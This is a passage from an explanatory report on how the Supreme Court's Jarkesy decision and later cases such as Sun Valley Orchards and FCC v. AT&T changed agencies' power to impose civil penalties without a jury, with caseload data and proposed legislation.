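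Congress might also write laws that avoid the test. For example, it could fine any adviser who printed an auditor's name without first filing the auditor's written consent. Jarkesy would have broken that rule with every newsletter that named KPMG, and an official could establish this without deciding whether he had lied. Because Roberts insisted on substance, Congress could not avoid the test simply by renaming fraud, but a law that punished the missing document instead of the lie might survive.

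The test therefore works for ordinary fraud and for technical rules with no older equivalent, but gives judges little help with the many penalties in between. The Congressional Research Service expected lower courts would have to work out how close the resemblance had to be. Sotomayor's rule would be much easier to apply, because any government claim under a valid statute could go to an agency. But it would let Congress decide, case by case, whether people facing government fines got a jury.

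### What the ruling left open

The Court's holding covers civil penalties for securities fraud. The Court did not decide whether the SEC can still use its own tribunal to bar someone from the industry for fraud, or to make them return their profits. Jarkesy escaped both sanctions as well, because the Fifth Circuit had thrown out the whole order.

Roberts's reasoning applies whether or not a defendant is registered, so it rules out in-house fines for fraud under the 1990 law as well as the 2010 law that he and Gorsuch emphasised. The commissioners had written in 2020 that they did not need the 2010 law to fine Jarkesy, because older statutes let them impose penalties when deciding whether to bar someone from the industry.

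Roberts did not consider the Fifth Circuit's other two grounds, which remained binding on courts in its three states. Either ground could disrupt agencies more than the jury right does. The rule on removing judges, for instance, applies to administrative law judges across the government, including those who never impose a fine.

Some agencies cannot sue in court. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress could give them that power or have the Justice Department sue for them. Congress could also let defendants choose between moving their cases to court for a jury trial and keeping the cheaper agency hearing.

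Gorsuch wrote that the SEC remained free to bring its charges against Jarkesy before a jury. But the government normally has five years to sue for a penalty, and most of the conduct dated from 2007 to 2010, so a new suit for a fine would probably have come years too late.

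## Which agency penalties need a jury after Jarkesy, 2024 to 2026

*Jarkesy* held that people are entitled to a jury trial when the SEC seeks to fine them for securities fraud. Many people fined by other agencies, in cases over paint shipments, nursing homes, bank loans and farm work, argued that the ruling protected them too. Appeals courts generally accepted that a civil penalty is the kind of remedy that calls for a jury. They disagreed about the public rights exception, which Chief Justice Roberts had declined to define.

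### Old claims and old fields

The Congressional Research Service found two approaches in the appeals courts. Some judges ask whether Congress took a claim that people could already bring at common law and gave it to an agency under a new name. If Congress wrote new rules instead, the agency can enforce them itself. Other judges ask whether officials, rather than courts, have a long history of deciding disputes in that field. Five decisions show how the approaches work:

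| Case | Accusation | Court's main reason | Can the agency fine in-house? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Axalta* (Third Circuit) | Breaking rules on sending hazardous goods by air | Technical rules with no common-law source | Yes |
| *Sligo Creek* (Fourth Circuit) | Breaking health and safety rules for nursing homes in Medicare | New duties that apply even if nobody suffers harm | Yes |
| *Ortega* (Fifth Circuit) | Unsafe banking and breach of fiduciary duty | Officials have long supervised banks | Yes |
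| *Bonan* (Seventh Circuit) | Similar accusations against a bank's board member | No matching common-law claim against bank directors | Yes |
| *Texas Tobacco Barn* (Fifth Circuit) | Selling unauthorised flavoured vapes | Resembles old claims over bad food and cheating | No |

*Axalta* was the easiest of the five cases. The Federal Aviation Administration had fined a paint supplier $1,900, according to Arnold & Porter's *From ALJs to Article III* (2025), a law firm's review of the litigation. The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, saw no difference between detailed rules for packing flammable paint and the trench rules in *Atlas Roofing*.

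The Fourth Circuit reasoned similarly in *Sligo Creek*, but added that a common-law suit required actual harm as well as a legal wrong, while the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) can fine a nursing home even when no resident has been harmed or is in immediate danger of harm. That distinction is weak on its own, because the SEC did not have to prove harm in *Jarkesy* either and still lost. The court's better reasons were that the rules were detailed and covered only homes that had chosen to join Medicare.

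In *Ortega*, the Fifth Circuit applied a "historical and categorical" test. It traced federal supervision of banks through statutes and Supreme Court opinions going back to 1903, and concluded that Congress could leave the whole field to officials. This approach can therefore help an agency. A court that looked only for old claims might have hesitated over breach of fiduciary duty, the failure to act loyally for someone whose interests you look after, because that claim is much older than one over a badly packed tin of paint.

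The Seventh Circuit did look into that question in *Bonan* and found that judges in equity had enforced fiduciary duties at the founding, but apparently not against bank directors. The ban on "unsafe or unsound" practices probably came from nineteenth-century state banking laws. The Congressional Research Service groups *Bonan* with *Ortega* because both relied on history, though the Seventh Circuit searched for old claims much as the Third Circuit did.

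The approaches lead to different results in a case like *Texas Tobacco Barn*. The Fifth Circuit compared HHS's case against the vape seller with old suits over "bad provisions or wine" and over false claims of superior quality. It expected HHS to show that officials alone could historically have decided such cases, and HHS could not. The court was not persuaded by the argument that Congress had created a new and comprehensive system for regulating tobacco.

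The comparison with wine is strained because a buyer who sued over bad wine was complaining about its quality, while HHS complained that the seller's products lacked authorisation, which an official can check without deciding whether they hurt anyone. The Third Circuit would probably have let HHS decide the case itself. The Fifth Circuit's demand for a long history is also hard to reconcile with *Atlas Roofing*, which the Supreme Court has not overruled, since workplace safety had no such history in 1970.

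### An order with no fine

In March 2026, the Fifth Circuit extended *Jarkesy* to an order that imposed no fine. After a hearing before an administrative law judge, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had found that Intuit, which sells tax software, misled customers by advertising its products as free. The FTC ordered the company not to advertise them that way for twenty years.

The Seventh Amendment did not apply to Intuit's case, because an order to stop doing something is equitable relief. The Fifth Circuit instead relied on Article III, which gives the federal courts power over cases "in Law and Equity", so it concluded that a private-rights claim belongs before a life-tenured judge whichever kind of relief the government wants. It thought deceptive advertising closely resembled the old claims of deceit and fraud, and that a general ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" was nothing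 like a building code.

This follows naturally from *Jarkesy*. Roberts had said that a claim resembling a common-law suit presumptively belongs in an Article III court, and his reasoning did not depend on the agency seeking a fine. The same reasoning could also stop the SEC from using its own tribunal to bar people from the industry for fraud, a question *Jarkesy* left undecided. But a company in Intuit's position gains only an independent judge, not a jury.

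The government did not ask the Supreme Court to review the decision. The decision binds courts only in the Fifth Circuit's three states, but its practical reach is wider because a company can appeal an FTC order in any circuit where it used the disputed practice. A national advertiser can therefore usually choose the Fifth Circuit.

Trial courts have sometimes gone further with less explanation. *Finding Jarkesy's Limit*, an article on the regulation blog Notice & Comment, describes a ruling that stopped the National Labor Relations Board from seeking damages for unfair labour practices. According to the article, the ruling did not discuss the public rights exception. The author works for a legal organisation that supported the government in the Supreme Court's 2026 case on telephone carriers, but the omission is serious because under *Jarkesy* the exception can decide the case.

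### The farm and its job order

The Supreme Court has now taken up the public rights exception in a case about Sun Valley Orchards, a New Jersey vegetable farm. In 2015, the farm hired 51 domestic workers and 96 foreign workers on H-2A visas, which are for seasonal farm work. Employers using these visas must first offer the jobs to Americans, on terms at least as good as those the foreign workers get. The terms go into a "job order", which serves as the employment contract if the parties sign no other.

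Investigators from the Department of Labor visited that year and concluded that the farm had broken its promises. Hardiman (2025), in *Sun Valley Orchards, LLC v. U.S. Department of Labor*, the Third Circuit's opinion, itemised what the department demanded:

| What the department found | Civil penalty | Back wages |
|---|---|---|
| Missing window screens, no hot water at some sinks, mattresses on the floor | $3,600 | None |
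| No proper kitchen access, charges for meals without notice, drinks sold at a profit | $198,450 | $234,079 |
| Worn tyres, a broken signal light, drivers without valid licences | $7,500 | None |
| Workers pushed to go home before the contract ended | $2,700 | $135,624 |
| Total | $212,250 | $369,703 |

An administrative law judge reduced the total slightly, to about $557,000, and the department's review board upheld that figure. The farm sued and lost in the trial court, but the Third Circuit ruled for it in July 2025.

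Judge Thomas Hardiman's opinion treated the case as a contract dispute. The regulations set what the job order had to contain, but the department was enforcing the order itself. Its lawyers had argued that Sun Valley violated "contractual obligations", and the administrative law judge had found a breach of "a material term". Courts of law had always heard contract claims. The penalties were legal relief, and so were the back wages, because the department had imposed them partly to deter other farms. Hardiman distinguished *Axalta*, which his court had decided two weeks earlier, because the duty to pack the paint properly in that case did not come from a contract.

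The department answered that the case was about immigration, one of the fields *Jarkesy* left to officials. Hardiman agreed that officials could decide whom to admit and exclude, but thought a dispute over meals and wages was well outside that tradition.

His analogy works best for the last item in the table. The farm had guaranteed three-quarters of the promised hours, and a worker it sent home early could have sued for the pay. The analogy is much weaker for the housing, which Sun Valley had promised would meet federal workplace safety standards. Those standards come from the same system of rules that officials can enforce without a jury under *Atlas Roofing*. On Hardiman's reasoning, such a standard has to be enforced in court once it is copied into a job order.

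Critics have pointed to the same weakness on immigration grounds. OnLabor's *Aftershocks of Jarkesy* pointed out that without immigration law there would have been nothing to enforce, and asked how contract-like a statute must be before an agency loses its power. A group of law professors, in a supporting brief in *Department of Labor v. Sun Valley Orchards, LLC* (2026), stressed that the 96 workers could enter the country only because Congress had created the programme. These are good arguments for treating admission to the programme as a public right, but they are weaker for monetary claims, because Congress could attach almost any private dispute to a government programme in the same way.

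In April 2026, the Supreme Court agreed to hear the government's appeal on whether Article III prevents the department from deciding these cases itself, and whether the statute gives it that power. The statute lets the Secretary of Labor take necessary actions, "including imposing appropriate penalties", but does not mention a tribunal. California Farm Bureau's *Department of Labor v. Sun Valley Orchards* argues that Congress meant the department to prove its case in an ordinary court. If the justices agree, the farm would win and the Court could leave the constitutional question for another case.

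The justices seemed divided at the argument on 10 November 2026. Chief Justice Roberts suggested that the government was stretching its power over immigration beyond the reasons for having it, according to NPR's *Supreme Court seems split over federal agencies' ability to fine* (2026). Justice Thomas similarly told the government's lawyer, Sarah Harris, "You can't rely on immigration as a basis for this", according to The Highland County Press' *U.S. Supreme Court appears split on migrant labor dispute*. When Justice Kagan asked why agencies shouldn't always go to court, Harris replied that this would be "catastrophic", because the government lacked the resources and many violations would go unpunished.

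Two justices also criticized the position of Sun Valley's lawyer, which Justice Kavanaugh thought was "at war with clarity" and Justice Alito called a hodgepodge. Harris told the justices that an unclear ruling would be even worse for the government than a clear defeat, which would at least tell officials what to ask Congress for. The farm has gone out of business.

The Court had not ruled by late November 2026. Even a government victory might not settle the dispute between the appeals courts, because a ruling that farm workers' conditions fall under immigration would do little to resolve cases about vapes or bank directors.

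### Orders that bind nobody

The agencies in all these cases had issued binding orders. In *FCC v. AT&T*, decided on 4 June 2026, the Supreme Court considered penalties that an agency announces but cannot collect.

Mobile phones connect to nearby masts, so carriers know roughly where their customers are. Until 2019, carriers sold this information through intermediaries to businesses such as roadside assistance companies. In 2018, journalists reported that Securus, which located phones for law enforcement, had given data to a Missouri sheriff who uploaded irrelevant documents instead of legal authorisation. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) concluded that the carriers had failed to take reasonable steps to protect the data. In 2024, it fined T-Mobile about $80 million, AT&T $57 million, Verizon $47 million and Sprint $12 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's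 *FCC v. AT&T* (2026).

The procedure comes from two sections of the Communications Act. Section 503 lets the FCC send a company a "notice of apparent liability", which sets out the suspected violation and the facts. The company replies in writing, and the FCC then issues a forfeiture order, which states whether the company is liable and for how much. Section 503 also allows a formal hearing before an administrative law judge, but the FCC does not use it. Under section 504, if the company doesn't pay, the Justice Department may sue it within five years, and the court must hold a de novo trial.

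All four carriers paid and then appealed, arguing that the FCC had punished them without a jury. The Fifth Circuit cancelled AT&T's penalty because, in its view, the FCC had found the facts and imposed the punishment before any jury could sit. Appeals courts in New York and Washington upheld the other penalties because the carriers could have refused to pay and waited for a trial.

In *FCC v. AT&T, Inc.* (2026), the Supreme Court sided with the FCC by eight votes to one. Roberts wrote that the Seventh Amendment requires only that a party can have a jury decide the facts before anyone conclusively settles what the party owes, and does not specify at what stage of the dispute the jury must sit.

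He relied on two cases. In *Meeker v. Lehigh Valley Railroad* (1915), a commission ordered a railway to pay damages to an overcharged customer, who could enforce the order only by winning a jury trial. In *Ex parte Peterson* (1920), a trial judge appointed an auditor to report on disputed coal deliveries before the jury heard the case. The Court allowed both procedures because the jury still made the final decision. AT&T's position was better than the railway's because the jury in *Meeker* could treat the commission's report as evidence, whereas a court under section 504 must proceed as if the FCC had found nothing.

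Roberts then considered whether the order itself required AT&T to pay. The FCC cannot seize a company's assets, and a company that refuses to pay owes no interest or extra penalty. Section 504 forbids the FCC from using an unpaid order against the company in other proceedings until a court has ordered payment. The order's only legal effect was to let the Justice Department sue.

*Jarkesy* was different because the SEC's penalties took effect without a trial. The SEC could take money from a person's wages or tax refund, and if it went to court to collect, no jury could reconsider whether the person had broken the law.

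### One penalty by both routes

AT&T's penalty was $57,265,625. Under the rules as the Court now explains them, the company's choice looks like this:

| | Pay and appeal | Refuse and wait |
|---|---|---|
| When AT&T pays | Before it appeals | Only if it loses at trial |
| Who must go to court | AT&T | The Justice Department, within five years |
| Who decides the facts | The FCC, with limited review by appeals judges | A jury, starting afresh |
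| Who decides the law | Appeals judges | The trial judge, without deferring to the FCC |
| If nobody goes to court | The government keeps the money | AT&T keeps the money |

By paying and appealing, AT&T gets a prompt answer to its legal objections, but the judges work from the FCC's written record and largely accept its findings. If AT&T had a good factual defence, such as evidence that its safeguards were reasonable, this would be a poor place to present it. (Both sides assumed that AT&T had to pay before it could appeal, and the Court did not decide whether they were right.)

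If AT&T refuses to pay the $57 million penalty, it keeps the money unless the Justice Department sues and wins. If the department doesn't sue, there is no jury trial and no one can collect the penalty. If it does sue, it has to prove that AT&T failed to protect the data. Under *Tull*, the judge might still set the amount after a jury found the company liable. If AT&T lost a trial that ended in 2030, it could owe the same sum it might have paid in 2024, without interest for the years between.

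So refusing looks financially better for a company with a reasonable defence, unless legal fees would use up the gain. The Congressional Research Service expects more companies to refuse now that they know the orders don't bind them.

### Pressure to pay

The carriers argued that they did not really have this freedom. They said that no company wants to defy its main regulator, and that a carrier that refused to pay might spend five years under a public finding of guilt without ever getting a trial. The Constitution forbids the government from burdening a right so heavily that people give it up, and the carriers thought the FCC's system did that.

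Roberts replied that the Seventh Amendment applies only to suits. If the Justice Department never sues, there is nothing for a jury to decide, just as a defendant has no right to a trial once the prosecutor drops the charges. He also thought the harm from waiting was modest. The FCC could consider the same conduct in a later proceeding, but the company could contest the facts again. The company's reputation could suffer, but a lawsuit or an indictment also brings bad publicity before a jury hears the evidence.

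He then compared the carriers with criminal defendants. The Court has long allowed prosecutors to offer a shorter sentence for a guilty plea than the defendant would probably get after a trial. If that pressure is lawful, he reasoned, the risk of bad publicity must be lawful too. The argument is hard to fault as precedent, but it sets a low standard. Almost every federal defendant pleads guilty under that pressure, so a jury right that meets the standard may rarely lead to a trial. When AT&T and Verizon paid, no carrier had had a jury trial under section 504.

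In his dissent, Thomas agreed with the majority about how the system should work from now on, but he did not believe it had worked that way in 2024. He pointed out that several courts had refused to let companies challenge the FCC's legal conclusions in a section 504 case, and some had limited challenges to the amount of the penalty. Because AT&T is a national carrier, the government could have sued it in one of those courts, where it would have got a trial on only part of its case.

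Thomas also doubted that AT&T could have known it was free to ignore the order. The FCC had written that the company "IS LIABLE" and "shall" pay within thirty days, and its regulations had the same effect. It had also claimed in the order that it could impose such penalties without a jury, and it told the Supreme Court otherwise only after the carriers had paid more than $100 million. Thomas would have given the carriers another chance now that the law was clear.

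He had the better argument about the payments. Roberts declined to speculate about where the government might have sued, partly because the carriers had not raised the point, but that does not explain why a company should have disregarded an order to pay. The majority left open whether the FCC had misled the carriers and whether they could get their money back. On 17 August the justices refused Verizon's request for a rehearing, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's docket in *Verizon Communications Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* (2025).

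The ruling protects other penalties with the same structure. At least eleven other federal statutes have similar procedures, according to a brief cited by the Congressional Research Service. For example, the agency that regulates hydropower can assess a penalty after an informal hearing. If the company has not paid within 60 days, the agency must sue, and the court reviews the law and the facts afresh. Courts no longer have to decide whether the claim behind such a penalty resembles a common-law claim, but they still have to decide this for agencies whose orders take effect at once.

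### Tax penalties and state agencies

Trial courts had already split over when the jury trial must take place in tax cases. In September 2025, a federal judge in northern Texas dismissed the government's suit to collect penalties over foreign bank accounts in *United States v. Sagoo*. The judge reasoned that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had acted as "prosecutor, jury, and judge" when it assessed the penalties, so a trial afterwards came too late. A few days later, in *HDH Group v. United States*, a federal court in western Pennsylvania upheld other IRS penalties because the taxpayer could get a de novo jury trial after the assessment. Arnold & Porter describes both rulings and a Tax Court decision, *Silver Moss Properties v. Commissioner*, which held that civil tax fraud penalties fall within the public rights exception.

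*FCC v. AT&T* undercuts the reasoning in *Sagoo*, which closely resembles the Fifth Circuit's view of the FCC. An agency may reach its own conclusion first if a jury can then decide the case afresh. But the Supreme Court's decision also depended on the FCC's inability to make anyone pay before the trial. Where the IRS can collect first, the taxpayer gets a jury only afterward, in a suit for a refund. The government would then need the argument from *Silver Moss* that taxation has always been a matter for officials. That argument has strong historical support, going back to Swartwout's customs debts, although a penalty for fraud is further from ordinary tax collection than a bill for unpaid duties.

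None of these rulings protects someone whom a state agency fines under state law. The Seventh Amendment guarantees juries only in federal courts, so a restaurant owner or doctor facing such a fine has to rely on the state's constitution. Most state constitutions contain a civil jury right, often with wording like the Seventh Amendment's about preserving it. State judges decide what that wording covers, and they may follow *Jarkesy*, keep to the broader reading of *Atlas Roofing*, or rely on their own state's history.

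## What agencies did after Jarkesy

The SEC had largely stopped bringing contested fraud cases in-house years before the Supreme Court ruled in *Jarkesy* that it could not fine people for fraud in those proceedings. The change of administration in January 2025 also caused much of the fall in the SEC's cases since 2024. *Jarkesy* led agencies to drop only a small number of cases.

### The SEC's earlier retreat

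In fiscal year 2015, the SEC filed 645 cases in-house and 162 in federal court, according to *The SEC's Administrative Law Courts Are At A Crossroads*, an analysis by the law firm Carlton Fields. The in-house share was 80%. It had usually been about 60%, according to *Beyond Jarkesy* (Uyeda and Marinaro, 2025). Mark Uyeda is an SEC commissioner and was acting chairman for part of 2025. The shift was largest for insider-trading cases, of which the SEC filed 2% in-house in fiscal year 2013 and 35% in the first half of fiscal year 2015.

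But the SEC had begun taking contested cases back to court years before *Jarkesy*. From July to September 2015, while defendants were challenging the legality of its in-house tribunal, the SEC sent only 4 of its 36 contested cases to its own judges. Four days after the *Jarkesy* ruling, Fike, Wernick and Shen (2024) wrote in *The SEC's Evolving Enforcement Authority* that the agency had not filed litigated fraud cases in-house "for many years". Rebecca Fike had been an SEC enforcement lawyer.

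The SEC's caseload reports support her. Its judges received 139 new cases between April and September 2014, according to Mintz's *Three Take-Aways from the SEC's Six-Month Report on Administrative Proceedings* (2014). The SEC's *Report on Administrative Proceedings* (2025) and the SEC's *Report on Administrative Proceedings* (2026) give these figures for the period around *Jarkesy*:

| Period | New cases before SEC judges | New cases before the commissioners |
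|---|---|---|
| October 2023 to March 2024 | 0 | 25 |
| April to September 2024 (*Jarkesy* decided in June) | 0 | 47 |
| October 2024 to March 2025 | 4 | 61 |
| April to September 2025 | 0 | 25 |
| October 2025 to March 2026 | 2 | 7 |

The judges were getting no new cases before *Jarkesy*, so the decision could not have emptied their docket. They received six in the following two years, but the reports give only totals, so those cases may not have involved fraud or fines.

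The commissioners' own cases rose after the ruling and then almost disappeared. Most of them were probably against companies with overdue financial reports. Based on the percentages for that category in *First Half of FY26 SEC Enforcement Activity* (Huffman and Jindra, 2026), the SEC brought about 58, 26 and 4 such cases in the last three periods, close to the table's 61, 25 and 7 for the commissioners' own cases. The SEC usually cancels the registration of the company's shares rather than fining it, so *Jarkesy* does not directly affect these cases.

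### Fewer cases of every kind

The SEC's total caseload has fallen by 40% since the year of the ruling. In standalone cases, the SEC makes new accusations. Follow-on cases are in-house proceedings in which it usually seeks to bar someone from the industry after a conviction or court order. The totals below come from WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026). The standalone figures for the first two years come from Going Concern's *The SEC Cooled It on Enforcements But Hit a New High* and a law-firm memorandum by Meharban, Esmaili and Cohen.

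| Fiscal year, ending in September | All cases | Standalone | Follow-on and overdue reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 583 | 431 | 152 |
| 2025 | 456 | 303 | 153 |
| 2026 | 348 | 235 | 113 |

The timing suggests that *Jarkesy* had little to do with the fall in SEC cases. Between October 2024 and March 2025, just after the ruling, the SEC brought 312 cases, more than in the first half of any other fiscal year since 2018. It brought 144 in the next six months and 92 in the six after that. Joe Biden's SEC chairman left in January 2025, and Donald Trump's choice, Paul Atkins, took over in April.

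Huffman and Jindra attribute the slowdown to the new leadership, low staffing and the government shutdown of October and November 2025. FTI Consulting's *SEC FY 2025 Results* reports that the enforcement division lost 18% of its staff in fiscal year 2025 and that the new leadership stopped bringing some kinds of case, such as those against cryptocurrency firms for failing to register. *Jarkesy* may have contributed a little, since litigating in court costs the SEC more, but the slowdown came too late and too suddenly for the decision to be the main cause.

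The annual totals combine court cases with in-house ones and settled cases with contested ones, so they cannot show whether the SEC now settles fewer cases in-house than it did in 2015.

### Cases the SEC dropped

*Jarkesy* most clearly affected the SEC's cases against accountants. Under Rule 102(e), the SEC can censure accountants, lawyers and other professionals or bar them from practising before it. Between August and November 2024, it dismissed seven such cases against accountants, according to Carlton Fields' *Jarkesy May Reshape SEC Enforcement Against Professionals*. The SEC had sought fines in only four of them, so it went further than the ruling required by dismissing the other three.

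The SEC did not explain why it dismissed the cases. Peavler, Singer and Désiré (2024) pointed out in *SEC Dismisses In-House Proceedings Against Accountants Following Jarkesy* that the first two accountants to have their cases dismissed had both sued the SEC in federal court over its use of the in-house tribunal. The SEC may have dropped the cases to avoid a broader defeat. Justice Gorsuch, for instance, had argued in his Jarkesy concurrence that due process itself required a court.

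None of the dismissals gave an accountant a jury trial. The SEC can bring almost any other case in federal court, but it can bring Rule 102(e) cases only before its own tribunal. The SEC had used the threat of that tribunal to get large settlements from professionals. Peavler and colleagues expected professionals to resist the SEC's terms more often without that threat.

The SEC gained another reason to avoid its own judges in February 2025, when the Justice Department announced that it would no longer defend the judges' two layers of protection against removal, which the Fifth Circuit had rejected in *Jarkesy*. The law firm Carlton Fields doubted that the SEC would start new contested cases before judges whose position the government considered unconstitutional. The judges might therefore have had little work in 2025 even if the Supreme Court had ruled for the SEC on juries.

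### Agencies with no choice of forum

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate electricity and gas, ended its pending in-house proceedings in September 2024. The law firm Arnold & Porter calls this a major shift towards suing in federal court. Justice Sotomayor had listed FERC among the agencies that could seek penalties only in-house, but FERC can already sue to collect some hydropower penalties.

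Other agencies have fewer options. The Department of Agriculture and the workplace and mine safety commissions were also on Sotomayor's list. The law firm King & Spalding adds federal banking regulators and says many of them cannot take their claims to a trial court. Without a new statute, an agency that cannot go to a trial court must keep using its own tribunal or give up the penalty.

Agencies have mostly kept their tribunals and defended them when companies sue, and few have rewritten their rules. According to Arnold & Porter, some have changed the charges they bring or the remedies they request to avoid seeking punitive payments in-house. Others, such as the FCC, rely on procedures that offer a jury later.

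Judges have usually sided with the agencies. Bloomberg Law's *Agencies Avoid Disaster After High Court's In-House Judge Ruling* (2025) counted 38 rulings on challenges based on *Jarkesy*. Agencies won 34 of them, seven of nine in the appeals courts and 27 of 29 in the trial courts. Some of these wins were only procedural, because several judges held that a company had to finish its in-house case before objecting. The count ends before the Fifth Circuit ruled for Intuit and the vape seller in 2026. It also lists AT&T's case as an agency loss, but the Supreme Court has since decided that case in the FCC's favour.

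### How many cases could move to court

*Beyond Jarkesy* (Yeatman, 2026), from the libertarian Pacific Legal Foundation, estimates how many agency cases *Jarkesy* could affect. It counts the cases that federal agencies decide each year and sorts them into private-rights cases, which belong in court, and public-rights cases, which agencies can keep. Only 1 to 2% involved private rights. The share was 1.5% in fiscal year 2022, which had the fullest data.

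The survey covers more than 30 departments and agencies. Scacchi's *Doomsday Predictions About Jarkesy Just Don’t Add Up* puts the public-rights cases, including disputes over benefits, immigration and taxes, at roughly 900,000 a year. About 13,000 other cases might involve private rights. The 13,000 figure is meant as an upper limit, because Yeatman deliberately read the ruling more broadly than he thought realistic. Scacchi, who also works for the foundation, concludes that at least about 1,900 enforcement actions a year should go to court.

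The foundation has an interest in a low count. It represents people in disputes with agency tribunals, including a horse exhibitor whom the Department of Agriculture accused of showing a deliberately injured horse. *With Jarkesy’s dire consequences unfounded, restoring due process is now both essential* (Scacchi and Caruso, 2026) describes his case. One of the foundation's lawyers wrote in Bloomberg Law's *The Supreme Court Puts In-House Tribunals on the Chopping Block* that he and his colleagues meant to "end such executive adjudication" of private rights. A low count makes that change look manageable. But Yeatman's broad reading raises the count, which makes his upper limit more credible.

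The percentage is not very informative because the total includes Social Security cases. The Social Security Administration's judges handle roughly 700,000 cases a year, according to Fike and colleagues, and *Jarkesy* still lets officials decide claims for government benefits. The 13,000 cases would be about 6% of the total without those claims, and a much higher share of the cases in which an agency wants to punish someone. The survey also counts only cases that agencies decided, although the prospect of an in-house hearing affects the terms on which people settle.

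Sotomayor warned in her dissent of a "massive sea change" and said that "dozens of agencies could be stripped of their power" to enforce the law. Scacchi replies that moving 1,900 to 13,000 cases a year to the federal courts would not overwhelm them. This is a good answer to commentators who thought the ruling threatened hundreds of thousands of cases, but Sotomayor's warning was about agencies and statutes, not caseloads. An agency that decides fifty penalty cases a year would barely affect Yeatman's percentage, but it could no longer fine anyone if all fifty required a court and no statute let it sue.

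The effect on the courts would also depend on how many cases went to trial. If one in ten of the 13,000 did, there would be 1,300 more trials a year, a large increase compared with the 1,563 federal criminal convictions at trial in fiscal year 2025. If one in a hundred did, there would be only 130 more.

Most agencies that fined people in-house before *Jarkesy* can still do so, largely because lower courts have read the ruling narrowly. Sotomayor's worst fears have therefore not come true so far, but a broad ruling for the farm in *Sun Valley* could change that.

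### Why so few cases reach a jury

None of these counts shows how many agency penalty cases have reached a jury since June 2024, or who won. Bloomberg Law counted rulings about where a case belongs, and the SEC's caseload reports cover only its in-house cases. The number of jury trials is probably small. Most SEC defendants never contest the case, and even in the two years to February 2016, when the agency was bringing far more cases, it took only 35 defendants to trial in court.

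The cost of a trial explains much of this. Suppose the SEC offers to settle with an investment adviser for $200,000, and defending the case through a jury trial would cost her $500,000 in legal fees. If she cannot recover those fees, settling is cheaper even if she is certain to win. Settling also avoids months of trial publicity, and the SEC reduces penalties for people who report their own violations and cooperate. The right to a jury may still get her a better offer, because a trial is expensive for the SEC too.

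The SEC can still impose large fines in-house, without a jury, if the defendant agrees to settle. Defendants who settle often prefer this route because the SEC can file and settle the case on the same day, and both sides have more control over the process than in court. Fike and colleagues saw nothing in *Jarkesy* to prevent such settlements. In January 2026, nineteen months after the ruling, the food company Archer-Daniels-Midland agreed to a $40 million fine in an in-house case over improper accounting and misleading disclosures.

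Jason Mazzone, a law professor at the University of Illinois, thinks this kind of consent could make *Jarkesy* nearly irrelevant. Legal Theory Blog's *Mazzone on Waiver of the Seventh Amendment After SEC v. Jarkesy* (2026) reproduces the abstract of his essay. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that a jury "must" hear common-law claims. Mazzone replies that this cannot be right, since people routinely give up jury trials in civil and criminal cases. If courts treat agency cases the same way, he expects that most will never reach a court and that juries will decide very few.

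But Mazzone also suggests that the Supreme Court might act differently here and limit the deals that agencies can make, because it distrusts powerful agencies more than it distrusts prosecutors. The Court could use the doctrine of unconstitutional conditions, which restricts the government's power to make people give up a right in return for a benefit. For example, a court might refuse to enforce a settlement if the agency had offered a licence in exchange for the defendant's jury right.

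After *FCC v. AT&T*, the Court seems less likely to become stricter with agencies than with prosecutors, because it defended the pressure on phone companies to pay by comparing it with plea bargaining.

Another theory of consent would apply even to people who never settle. Alex Platt, a law professor at the University of Kansas, told Bloomberg Law that agencies could argue that a business agrees to in-house hearings when it accepts a licence. Lawyers had raised this argument in two appeals by November 2025, one over securities and one over banking. Applying it would be simpler than comparing modern statutes with eighteenth-century lawsuits, but it could end the right to a jury in much of the regulated economy. Brokers and banks cannot operate without a licence, so they have much less choice than someone who accepts a settlement after seeing the evidence.

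### Bills to let defendants choose

Some members of Congress want to let defendants choose the forum. The *Seventh Amendment Restoration Act*, which Representative Harriet Hageman introduced in January 2025, would let anyone facing a case before an agency hearing officer move it to a federal trial court. The case would go to the district where the defendant lives or has its main place of business, according to PolicySoup, a site that tracks legislation. The bill was still in committee in July 2026.

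A statement from the Office of Congressman Derek Schmidt (2025), one of the bill's supporters, says the bill would apply *Jarkesy* to every federal agency. The bill would go further than *Jarkesy*, since it is not limited to fines or to claims that resemble old common-law suits. It would not guarantee a jury in every case, because a judge would normally decide alone if an agency wanted only an order to stop some practice.

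Under the bill, a defendant could keep the cheaper in-house hearing, which the Congressional Research Service notes would arguably be constitutional because both sides had agreed to it. The bill might also help agencies that cannot sue, since a defendant who wanted a jury would move the case to court for them. The main drawback would be for agencies with many small penalties, because a company could move a $1,900 case to court knowing that the agency would probably drop it.

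A narrower Senate bill, the FEAT Act of June 2026, covers certain disputes with the Department of the Interior, which manages much of the country's public land. Parties could move a case to federal court within 60 days, according to the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee's *Lee Introduces Legislation to End Forced Administrative Litigation*. Senator Cynthia Lummis argued that ranchers and energy companies wait years for the department's tribunals to decide appeals over grazing permits and mineral leases.

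Delay is a better argument for the bill than *Jarkesy*. A background paper from the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee says the Court held that most in-house proceedings for civil sanctions above twenty dollars violate the Seventh Amendment. That overstates the ruling, which covered only securities fraud and left disputes over public lands to officials.

The Pacific Legal Foundation is promoting a similar bill for the states, where the Seventh Amendment does not apply. One of its examples is Louisiana's State Board of Cosmetology, which hears challenges to the fines it imposes on beauticians and keeps the money. Scacchi and Caruso report that every case before the board between July 2023 and June 2024 ended in a fine. The board may have pursued only obvious violations, but its entire budget comes from fines and licence fees.

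## Why the courts acted

The Supreme Court struck down procedures that legislators had voted for, and few extra juries have sat as a result. Its legal reasons were mostly available decades earlier, when it approved similar procedures, so they don't explain the timing of its rulings. Two cases in which the Court declined to extend those rulings help to test other explanations. In *Oregon v. Ice* (2009), it let judges find the facts behind consecutive prison terms, and in *FCC v. AT&T* (2026), it let an agency announce a penalty before any jury had sat.

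| Case | Voted for the side that wanted a jury | Voted against |
|---|---|---|
| *Apprendi*, *Blakely*, *Booker* (2000–2005) | Stevens, Scalia, Souter, Thomas, Ginsburg | Rehnquist, O'Connor, Kennedy, Breyer |
| *Cunningham* (2007) | Stevens, Scalia, Souter, Thomas, Ginsburg, Roberts | Kennedy, Breyer, Alito |
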